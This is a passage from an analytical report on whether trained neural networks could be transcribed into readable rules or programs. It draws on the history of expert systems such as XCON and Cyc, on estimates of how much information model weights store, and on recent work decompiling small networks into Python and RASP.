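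Rules also went out of date, which mattered little for DENDRAL's chemistry but a great deal for a company that released new products every year.

Finally, expert systems were brittle outside the cases their builders had in mind. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explained in *Expert Systems* that MYCIN had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it, only links from symptoms to diseases. Rules of this kind often did not include the conditions under which they stopped being valid. DENDRAL matched human experts at interpreting instrument data only for the few families of molecules for which chemists had given it specialised rules.

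### XCON at Digital

The best-documented large expert system is XCON, originally called R1, which checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to find the missing or incompatible parts in each order and work out where the 90 or so components should go. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this with conventional programs.

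McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes the first version's development at Carnegie Mellon University. By April 1979, after three person-months of work, it had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, and McDermott was surprised that special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

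DEC then had six experts check the program's output for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The program went into regular use in January 1980, after less than one person-year of development.

XCON kept growing for years afterwards. *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history by kube-dojo, gives the counts for the early 1980s from a 1984 retrospective, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) gives the latest count.

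| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| End of 1980 | 850 | kube-dojo |
| 1982 | 2,000 | kube-dojo |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | kube-dojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway |

Some of this growth came from giving XCON more to do. Bobrow and colleagues classified about 2,500 rules that DEC added after the first version. Around 35% dealt with new types of computer, and another 15% with new tasks such as laying out cables. The other half refined what XCON already did. Adding that half to the original 750 gives roughly 2,000 rules for the original task, though some of the refinements probably concerned newer machines. On that estimate, the prototype that McDermott thought was half finished had about an eighth as many rules as the original task came to require.

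By 1987 DEC was changing about half of XCON's rules every year. Soloway reports that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and that DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language, RIME, to make it easier to maintain.

### Did the effort grow faster than the rules?

The total maintenance effort clearly grew. If half the rules change every year, a program with 6,200 rules needs 3,100 changes a year, even if it gains no new abilities. That is four times the number of rules the program had when it entered service. This upkeep would grow in proportion to the size of the system even if each change took no longer than before.

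Each rule also seems to have taken more work as XCON grew. The first 750 rules took less than one person-year. Bobrow and colleagues say that growing from 700 rules to about 3,500 took over 50 person-years, which is at most 56 new rules per person-year, less than a thirteenth of the early rate. (They were writing in 1986, but the other counts suggest that XCON reached 3,500 rules around 1984.) Much of that time must have gone into rewriting old rules. If DEC was already changing half of the rules each year, and XCON averaged 2,000 rules over the four years, then DEC rewrote 4,000 rules in addition to writing the 2,800 new ones. That makes about 136 rules per person-year, still less than a fifth of the early rate.

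This is only moderate evidence that the rules were getting in each other's way. The 50 person-years also covered work that had little to do with rules, such as using a faster language to rebuild the software that ran them. DEC's staff were also inexperienced. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the engineers who took over XCON were not AI specialists and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. A more experienced team might have kept closer to McDermott's pace. But Bobrow and colleagues mention that a correction could mean redesigning a whole set of rules because of how they interacted with earlier ones. DEC would also hardly have paid for a new language if inexperience had been the only problem.

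Later staffing figures are less reliable. The blog A History of AI reports, without citing a source, that XCON needed 59 technical staff by the late 1980s. If that is right, each handled about 53 changed rules a year, well below the estimate of 136 new and rewritten rules for the early 1980s. This would be weak evidence that the labor per rule was still rising.

### Systems that paid for themselves

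XCON was nevertheless a very good investment. It configured more than 97% of the orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers, and Bobrow and colleagues judged its maintenance costs high but "very worthwhile". Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of course notes, says that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was estimated to save DEC $25 million a year. The notes do not explain the source of the $25 million figure. Still, a staff of 59 at a generous $200,000 each would have cost about $12 million a year, so half the reported savings would have covered it.

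Small systems could be useful for far less effort. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* describes SACON, which told engineers how to set up a complicated program for simulating stresses in structures such as aircraft wings. Learning all of the simulator's options took about a year. SACON needed 170 rules, and a typical consultation lasted 25 minutes. Another system, CLOT, diagnosed bleeding disorders with 63 rules that its builders quickly got from a third-year medical student. No specialist had yet refined those rules, and Bennett and Engelmore expected the detailed work needed for expert performance to be "arduous".

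These systems also show that a small amount of the right knowledge can rule out many wrong answers. In one problem Feigenbaum describes, DENDRAL's knowledge of one instrument left more than 1.25 million candidate structures for a molecule. After the team added a simple theory of a second instrument, only the correct structure remained.

All these programs had a narrow job, a manageable set of terms and users who could tell when the answer was wrong. McDermott thought XCON might have failed if its first task had been even slightly different. DEC's older PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many supported parts as the machines XCON started with, and looser rules for combining them. He believed DEC would probably never have adopted XCON if the team had started with PDP-11s. XCON eventually handled them too, after several years of use on the easier machines.

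### Cyc and the hope that rules would start to write themselves

Douglas Lenat concluded that if expert systems failed outside their specialty because they lacked common sense, people could write the common sense down too. He had already written AM, a program that rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers from the basics of set theory. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge by hand as statements in formal logic, for example that people stay dead after they die.

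Lenat expected that after about a decade of hand entry, Cyc would know enough to understand ordinary text and would learn most of the rest by reading, with people mainly helping when it got stuck. This had not happened by the mid-1990s, and Lenat's company, Cycorp, kept paying people for decades to enter knowledge. Cyc eventually contained tens of millions of assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work, but it never learned from text on anything near the scale Lenat had planned.

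Cyc is harder to assess than XCON because Cycorp kept most of it private and outsiders had few chances to test it. It had some commercial uses. Its history counts most strongly against the forecast that a large enough set of hand-written rules would begin to extend itself. The programs that did learn to absorb knowledge by reading were neural networks, which stored it in weights that nobody could interpret.

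### From an expert to a network

A transcriber has much better access to a network than a knowledge engineer had to an expert. The transcriber can run the network on any number of inputs and record every intermediate number. This removes much of the first difficulty, because the transcriber doesn't have to rely on verbal explanations. Checking is also easier. DEC's six experts needed about 58 hours to go through 50 orders, whereas a computer can automatically compare a replacement with the original network on millions of tokens.

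The Stanford group had already tried learning rules from data instead of from people. Feigenbaum describes Meta-DENDRAL, a program that derived rules about how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs the fragments. It went through three stages:

1. For each measurement on a known molecule, list the breaks between atoms that could explain it.
2. Start from the most general rule possible, that anything can break off from anything, and make it more specific for as long as the evidence supports the result.
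3. Merge rules that rest on the same evidence, remove redundant ones, and adjust the rest to avoid cases that contradict them.

In some tests this reproduced rules that the group had earlier worked out with chemists. It also found rules for a class of complex molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully explained. Experts judged the new rules excellent, and a leading chemistry journal published them.

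So automation could replace the interviews, at least in a field like this one. But Meta-DENDRAL searched for rules about atoms and bonds, terms that chemists had spent more than a century developing. No such vocabulary exists for the inside of a language model, where the knowledge was never in the form of rules and the intermediate numbers have no names. Experts could also recognise a mistake in the program and explain it. McDermott found that each such conversation produced several new rules, one for the mistake and others that it brought to the expert's mind. A transcriber who finds an error in a replacement learns where it differs from the network, but has to work out why without an expert to explain it.

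Keeping the rules consistent looks easier in one respect, because a transcriber can always run the original network to settle what a rule should say. MYCIN's builders had no such final authority, and experts could disagree. But rules would still interact, so a correction to one part of a large program could break another.

Maintenance is harder to compare. A trained network stays the same until someone retrains it, so a finished transcription would need no upkeep. But a new model may come out within months. DEC could leave half of XCON's rules alone each year because most of its products carried over. A new model trained from scratch shares none of the old model's weights, so the transcriber might have to start again unless the readable terms found for the old model also fit the new one.

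Exceptions are likely to cause the same trouble as they did at DEC. R1's first rules handled simple orders within months, and most of the remaining work went into cases that nobody had thought to mention. A program that captures the usual behaviour of an attention head may also be quick to write but far from complete. Hayes and colleagues' programs, many of them very simple, could be at that stage. If so, forecasters should discount early successes heavily, since even McDermott, who developed R1, underestimated the number of rules still to come by a factor of about seven.

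Hand labour can be ruled out more firmly. Suppose a full transcription of a frontier model needed a million rules, an arbitrary figure that may well be too low. Writing them as fast as McDermott wrote the prototype would take 1,000 person-years. A team of 500 could just finish within the two years this forecast allows if the work never slowed. At XCON's later rate of 56 rules per person-year, meeting that deadline would take about 9,000 people. No group of that size works on interpretability, so a full transcription would have to come from programs that write and check the rules, including AI systems that do the knowledge engineer's job.

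## How long would a faithful transcription have to be?

The length of a transcription depends on both the language of the rules and how much the network has learned. A better extraction method can shorten a list of rules, as M-of-N did for the promoter network, but no method can describe a network in less space than its learned information requires.

### Turning a network into a tree

Exact conversions usually start from the ReLU, a neuron that outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is either on or off, and once we know which ones are on, the network reduces to a simple linear formula. Take an invented network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and two hidden neurons:

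$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

The output is $h_1 + h_2$. There are four on/off patterns:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_2 > x_1$ | Impossible |
| On | Off | $x_1 > x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
| Off | On | $x_2 > x_1$ | $x_2 - x_1$ |
| Off | Off | $x_1 = x_2$ | 0 |

This is already a decision tree. It tests $h_1$, then $h_2$, and has a formula at the end of each branch.

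Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, automated the procedure in a program called EC-DT. It adds one test per neuron, layer by layer, and discards branches whose conditions contradict each other. Each extra neuron can double the number of branches, so 10 neurons can give up to 1,024 branches and 100 neurons about 10^30. On networks with ten hidden neurons, EC-DT produced an average of about 10 to 282 rules, depending on the task, and the rules always matched the network.

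The rules were exact but hard to read. One network classified pixels as human skin or not from their blue, green and red values. An EC-DT rule for this network has 11 conditions, such as −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23. A standard tree-learning program produced a rule with only three conditions: blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. But its trees matched the skin networks on only about 92% of cases.

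*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exact tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network, though finding and storing all its branches remains a challenge. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extended the conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and wrote a much faster program, RENTT. They estimated that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take EC-DT about 6 × 10^49 years and RENTT between 3 and 30 minutes. (The EC-DT figure is probably far too low, because it comes from a power-law fit, while a full tree would have about 10^3,010 branches.)

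RENTT is fast because it builds only the branches that some training example uses. It therefore has to add a branch whenever a new input follows an unseen path. In a language model, nearly every passage would probably follow a new path, so the tree would have about one branch per passage and would be closer to a log of the model's activity than a description of how it works.

Ordinary networks have far fewer patterns than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found that a network with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs typically has about $m^d/d!$ patterns, however many layers it has. They checked this on two-dimensional slices through the input space of small digit-recognition networks. For 60 neurons, the formula gives about 1,800 patterns on such a slice, compared with a maximum of more than 10^18 for the whole network. Training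 barely changed the count. But the number of inputs is in the exponent. One MLP block of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, so if its neurons were ReLUs, the formula would give about 10^794 patterns.

Much of this length comes from using trees. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that $M$ neurons are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves. The network is shorter because its branches share neurons, whereas a tree repeats the shared steps on every branch. An ordinary program can also share steps, by defining a function once and calling it many times. The exponential growth is a good reason to avoid trees, but it doesn't rule out a short program.

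### How much information do the weights hold?

Gauderis and colleagues split a network's description length into the length of the explanation and the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's exact behaviour from it. For the earlier network that gets 800 of 10,000 sums wrong, the explanation `return a + b` is very short, but specifying which 800 sums are exceptions takes about 4,000 bits. A rule for when the carry goes missing might take a few hundred bits. If the errors follow no rule, specifying them takes about 4,000 bits in any language.

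In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much language models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together come to about 47 bits. Because the details were random, a model could get them right only by storing them. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The 2-bit figure held for models of many sizes and shapes, even those without MLP blocks. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

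*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. The figure depends on the task and training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers that memorised random labels.

We can use these measurements to estimate the length of a transcription. Assume that:

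- the model has a trillion weights;
- each weight holds 2 bits, all of which affect the model's behaviour;
- a page has 500 words, or 50 lines if it lists weights.

The first assumption is conservative for the largest models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the size of closed models from how many questions about obscure facts they answered correctly, and put GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15 trillion weights.

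The model then holds 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. The number of pages depends on how many bits each word carries. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have 20.5 billion words but less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is at most 0.68 bits per word. A bare table is denser. One of the invented biographies would fit in a row of about 12 words, or roughly 4 bits per word.

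| Form | Bits per page | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves, one per line | 100 | 20 billion |
| Encyclopedia or textbook prose | At most 340 | At least 5.9 billion |
| Bare table of facts | 2,000 | 1 billion |

English Wikipedia would fill about 9 million such pages, so even the bare table would be over 100 times as long. It would be one-twentieth as long as a printout of the weights. Both ratios would halve at 1 bit per weight and nearly double at 3.6 bits.

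The second assumption is the weakest. These experiments measured how much a model can store when trained on random facts, and a model trained on ordinary text may hold less. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding seven parts of junk text to one part of useful text could reduce the capacity for useful facts twentyfold. But Li's results suggest that capacity does limit real models. Among 93 open models, having ten times as many weights raised the share of test facts a model recalled by about 16 percentage points. In a related comparison of 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error.

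### The long tail of skills

The forecast allows some loss, so a transcription can leave out part of what the model knows. How much it can leave out depends on how the model's abilities are distributed. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta. The network either has a given piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first.

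Number the skills from most to least used, and suppose that skill $k$ helps on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the avoidable loss after learning $n$ skills is

$$L(n) - E \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. To halve the avoidable loss, a transcriber needs $n'$ rules, where $(n'/n)^{-\alpha} = 1/2$, so

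$$\frac{n'}{n} = 2^{1/\alpha}$$

If every skill takes up about the same number of weights, then $\alpha$ is also the exponent at which loss falls as models grow. DeepMind researchers estimated that exponent at 0.34 in 2022. With this value, each halving of the avoidable loss takes about 7.7 times as many rules. If a program had 1,000 rules, halving its avoidable loss would take 7,700, and reducing it to an eighth would take about 450,000. With an earlier OpenAI estimate of 0.076, which was made without subtracting $E$, each halving would take about 9,000 times as many rules.

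Later rules would also be harder to find. With an exponent of 0.34, the millionth rule applies to about 10,000 times fewer tokens than the thousandth, so a transcriber would have to search about 10,000 times as much text to find an example of it.

Under the same model, a transcriber could leave out only about the rarest 29% of skills. The forecast requires a replacement to recover half of the pretraining compute. If developers scale weights and training text up together, a model trained with half the compute would have about 71% as many weights, and so about 71% as many skills.

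The evidence for this account is mixed. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies followed roughly the right power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of weights, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that repeating the same text doesn't create new rare skills, so the length of the tail depends on the amount of distinct text as well as the number of weights. The quantization model gives only ratios, and nobody knows how many skills a frontier model has.

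### What the hardness theorems prove

Some transformers provably have no short equivalent in certain languages. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) compared transformers with linear temporal logic, whose formulas express properties of strings, such as "every b comes straight after an a". They studied simplified transformers in which each attention head picks out a single token. Some of these transformers are exponentially shorter than any equivalent formula, and doubly exponentially shorter than any equivalent finite automaton.

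The proof uses transformers that can check very long counters. One example accepts only strings that list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter after each, where only certain letters may follow one another. Each extra binary digit doubles the length of the list but adds little to the size of the transformer. A more complex construction gives small transformers whose shortest accepted string is doubly exponentially long. An automaton for such a transformer needs more states than that string has symbols. Otherwise, it would visit some state twice while reading the string, and cutting out the symbols read between those visits would leave a shorter string that it also accepts.

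The same work proves that, in the worst case, checking whether two such transformers accept exactly the same strings takes memory that grows exponentially with their size. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the search for the small part of a network that produces a given behaviour. It proves that many versions of this problem are intractable even for simple networks, and that accepting approximate answers often doesn't help.

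Other theorems guarantee that a translation exists but not that it is short. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that transformers with limited numerical precision recognise exactly the same languages as formulas in a logic that can count, with one level in the formula for each layer of the transformer. For a closely related logic, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives an upper limit on program size that grows as $2^{p^3 d}$, where $p$ is the number of bits of precision and $d$ is the length of the vectors. With 8 bits and vectors of 768 numbers, the exponent is 393,216.

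None of this proves that trained models lack short descriptions. The lower bounds are about transformers that mathematicians built to be hard to translate, and Hanin and Rolnick's results show how far ordinary networks can be from the worst case. A more flexible language can also make descriptions shorter. The more elaborate counting transformers need exponentially long formulas in temporal logic, but a short Python program could check the same strings because it can use loops and store numbers of any length. The theorems do make it unlikely that anyone will find a method that translates every possible network into a short, exact program, so a transcriber would have to rely on regularities that training happens to produce.

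### Shorter proofs and looser guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) measured how much precision a short account of a model loses. They trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then devised 102 computer-assisted ways to prove a minimum accuracy. The most direct way is to run the model on every input, which gives its exact accuracy. Four numbers between 0 and 63 make nearly 17 million possible inputs, and each additional number multiplies that by 64.

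A shorter proof has to use facts about the weights instead. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model worked, and that a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small remainders in the weights with no pattern a proof could use. A short proof has to assume the worst about each remainder, and these assumptions compound from one step of the computation to the next. If that happens in a transformer this small, it will probably be much worse in a frontier model with a hundred layers. A transcriber also has to either list the remainders, which makes the description longer, or leave them out and accept the loss.

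### Could the facts go in a table?

The obvious reply to the billion-page estimate is that most of those pages would be facts, which nobody needs to read from start to finish. The facts could be stored in a database, and people would have to understand only the algorithms that use them. The forecast's terms allow this. A row that lists 2014 as the year a certain hacking contest began has a clear meaning, and an engineer can search 250 gigabytes with ordinary tools.

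Good evidence suggests that algorithms take up less room than facts. Li divides a model's weights into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. The number of facts stored per weight has not measurably increased. But Li cites a finding that general capability per weight doubles about every 3.5 months, so that a 2026 model with 7 billion weights matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on standard benchmarks. The same procedures evidently fit into far fewer weights than earlier models used for them.

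If only 1% of the trillion-weight model is procedure, the program would still take 20 billion bits, or 10 million pages at the density of the bare table. At 50 lines a page, that is about 12 times the length of the Linux kernel. People maintain software on roughly this scale, but they don't have to work it out from weights. The 1% is a guess, however, and at 10% the program would be over 100 times as long as the kernel.

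Separating the facts from the algorithms would also be difficult. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a model has to pack knowledge tightly across all its layers to reach 2 bits per weight, so there may be no set of weights that could be replaced with a database without damaging the procedures. Language models also learn how likely one phrase is to follow another, and vague associations with people they have barely read about. Much of what they learn is of this kind, and it affects the loss but would be hard to organize into a table of names and values.

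A faithful table would also need the model's false beliefs. When Li asked models about obscure facts, successive versions of GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer less than 10% of the time. A transcriber could copy the correct entries from an encyclopedia and reuse them for the next model, but would have to extract most of the errors again from each new model. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan could leave out the errors, but an auditor needs them, and they are the hardest part of the table to compress.

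## How much of a trained network can be replaced by programs, equations or sentences?

Replacing part of a trained network and measuring what still works is the most direct way to learn how regular the network is. Since 2024, researchers have converted whole networks into short programs, but only small networks that each did a single task. In language models, programs, equations and sentences have replaced at most about a quarter of the weights, and usually far less. Some of these substitutes worked no better than deleting the part they replaced.

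### Recurrent networks rewritten in Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, which automatically converts a small recurrent network into a Python program. Their networks learned 62 simple tasks, such as adding two binary numbers or finding the largest number so far. Each network read one or two lists of 10 or 20 symbols, carrying a state from one step to the next. MIPS works as follows:

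1. Train networks of many sizes, and keep the smallest one found that gets every test case right.
2. Simplify its weights. Many sets of weights give exactly the same outputs, so MIPS looks for an equivalent set with more zeros and whole numbers.
3. Record the states that the network passes through, group them into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Build a table of how each state and input lead to the next state, and search for the shortest formula that fits it.
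5. Put the formulas into a Python loop.

In the network for binary addition, the states formed four tight clusters, enough to encode the output digit and the carry as two bits. If `c` and `d` are the new digits and `b` is the carry, MIPS wrote the output digit as `b ^ c ^ d` (1 if an odd number of the three are 1) and the next carry as `b+c+d>1`. This is ordinary column addition in base two. The researchers then used a program verifier to prove that the method adds binary numbers of any length, which testing could not have shown.

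States that encode whole numbers lie on an evenly spaced grid, though usually a stretched and shifted one. Suppose four states lie on a line at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the positions are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and MIPS can label the states with those whole numbers.

The simplification in step 2 can determine whether people can read the resulting program. One network added up the last five numbers it had received. Without the simplification, MIPS produced a program that was hard to follow, full of lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, MIPS produced a readable program that kept the last five numbers in five variables, shifted them by one place at every step, and returned their sum. Both programs are correct and about equally long.

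MIPS wrote a perfect program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 from input-output examples alone. Many of MIPS's failures were on slightly harder versions of tasks it had solved. It handled addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. The labelling in step 3 may be part of the reason, because MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters, and there are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10^13 for four.

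Michaud and colleagues describe two other main causes. Noise can put a few wrong entries into the table, so no short formula fits it exactly. Some networks also never form clusters. For example, a network that tracks whether 0s or 1s are in the majority can store the balance as a continuous quantity.

These experiments did not test whether MIPS can reproduce a network's mistakes. The researchers dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so any program that solved the task also matched the network. They also used the smallest network for each task, which removed much of the clutter that someone transcribing an ordinary network would find.

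### Transformers rewritten in RASP

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers can generate as many pairs of programs and weights as they need to train a decompiler. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) used randomly generated programs to train a transformer to translate compiled weights back into code. More than 70% of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals. But compiled weights are mostly zeros and follow regular patterns, unlike trained weights. The decompiler was also about a thousand times as large as the networks it could decompile.

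Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked on transformers that had learned their tasks from data. Their models were small versions of GPT-2 with one to four layers. They translated them into a dialect, D-RASP, with four main operations:

- `select` scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one.
- `aggregate` turns the scores into proportions and averages a variable over the earlier tokens.
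- `element_wise_op` applies a function to each token's variables separately, as an MLP block does.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token.

The translation starts with an exact rewriting. A transformer's running vector blends the token's identity, its position and everything that earlier components have added, while D-RASP keeps these apart as separate variables. At the input there are only two, the token and its position. A head's score for a pair of tokens then splits into four tables: token against token, token against position, position against token, and position against position. The token-against-token table is

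$$E^\top Q^\top K E$$

where $E$ holds the model's vector for each token, and $Q$ and $K$ are the matrices the head uses to compare vectors. The table has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. A reader can therefore look up how strongly, say, the token "7" draws on an earlier "8", which no single number in $Q$ or $K$ would reveal.

Components in later layers get a separate variable for every route by which information could have reached them. The resulting program matches the transformer exactly if and only if layer normalisation could be replaced by a fixed rescaling without changing the results. Layer normalisation rescales each vector before the transformer uses it, by an amount that depends on the vector itself.

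The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten and, after the first few layers, the number of lines by almost 100. A one-layer model takes 56 lines and a four-layer model takes 16,201,616. By the same formula, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would take about 6 × 10^32 lines.

The next stage therefore removes almost everything:

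1. Attach an adjustable gate to each connection, and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original's. This starts with whole groups of lines, so nobody has to write out the full program.
2. Replace the remaining MLP functions with simple named ones where the program still works, such as "keep only the largest entry".
3. Replace the remaining tables with named patterns such as "same token" or "previous position". Where no pattern fits, look for a table of whole numbers with few non-zero entries.

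The 16,201,616 lines came from a model that finds the most frequent character in a string. Pruning reduced them to a three-line program that calculates each character's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and converts the scores into probabilities. The one-layer model for the same task gave an equivalent three-line program, so the length of the final program depended on the task and not on the size of the model.

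Huang and colleagues counted a program as faithful if it matched the model on at least 90% of inputs, where a match meant agreeing at every position that counted in training. For 50-token answers, reaching 90% would take about 99.8% agreement on each token if mismatches were independent. In that respect the test is stricter than the 95% agreement this forecast requires, though the tasks are far easier than ordinary text.

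The method worked mainly on models that had learned a general rule. The researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model kept working on the longer inputs, and the researchers decompiled a model for each. On the other three, which included binary addition and parity, no model kept working and decompilation failed. The researchers also used 17 formal languages, each defined by a rule about which strings it allows. The best model generalised on 14 of these, and decompilation worked on nine of those 14. It failed on the three languages where the best model did not generalise.

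Many of the programs are algorithms that a person might have written. The program for copying a list that has no repeated tokens finds where the current token appeared earlier and outputs the token that came after it. The sorting program looks for the smallest number above the current one. The program for checking nested brackets compares the shares of opening and closing brackets.

Success also depended on chance. The method worked on models for brackets nested at most two, four or 12 deep but failed on the model for depth three, which was always right but needed layer normalisation. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers also retrained one design ten times from different random starting points. They decompiled 56 of the 80 models, including all ten for some tasks but only one of the ten for counting from one number to another.

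Six other models were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest ones. The researchers tried to match these models on short inputs only, which worked for three and made no difference for the other three. A network can therefore be right on almost every input it was trained for without containing any short program that this method can find. Language models could well have many such parts, since much of what they learn is facts and habits of phrasing that follow no general rule. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, though it may contain smaller programs. Researchers have already found heads in real language models that carry out the copying rule above.

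### Fitting a program to a model's answers

With large language models, it is easier to ignore the components and fit a program to the answers, as TREPAN did. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to recommend buying various houses, then had a small code-writing model look for a program that gave the same answers. The resulting program returned yes if the house cost under 150,000, had more than 1,000 square feet and was more than 0.2 (in an unstated unit) from a school. It matched Gemini on 87% of new cases. When they asked Gemini for its favourite of two numbers, a program that always returned the second one matched its answer 72% of the time.

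These programs each describe a single habit, but none could replace any part of the model. Many fits also look more informative than they are. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, fitted equations to the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. For the product of two three-digit numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$, their software chose

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

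The term $x_0 x_1$ is the right answer, and the fraction presumably fits some of the model's mistakes. But multiplying two numbers doesn't require a sine, and nothing suggests that the model computes one, so the equation is a worse explanation than $x_0 x_1$ even though it may be more faithful.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas replaced components inside working language models, using the Python programs for attention heads described at the start of this report. They scored each program by how much its table of proportions, $\hat{A}$, overlapped with the head's real table, $A$:

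$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose a head takes 70% from the first token, 20% from the second and 10% from the third, while the program takes everything from the first. The smaller of the two values for each token add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. A crude program can therefore score over 50% if the head draws mostly on one token.

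The paper's main text gives average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower figures, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, for what appears to be the same measure. Even on the lower figures, the programs put roughly three-quarters or more of the attention in the right places.

The scores don't measure how well the language model described each head it was asked about, because Hayes and colleagues tried every program on every head and kept the best match. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best match was a program written for a different head. Programs written for the heads themselves averaged only 46% for GPT-2 and 28% for TinyLlama. Many heads seem to follow a few common patterns, and searching a library of programs for these seems to work better than describing each head from its own examples.

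The researchers then replaced heads in order of overlap, starting with the best matches. Their best result was the 16% rise in perplexity mentioned earlier, measured on the same kind of children's stories they had used to write the programs. As a control, they gave each head a random program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that draws on the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. The pattern clearly matters, but this control is easy to beat, because a wrong pattern adds misleading information to the running sum, while a deleted head adds nothing. The programs did better than deletion at every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama only after the first quarter of the heads had been replaced.

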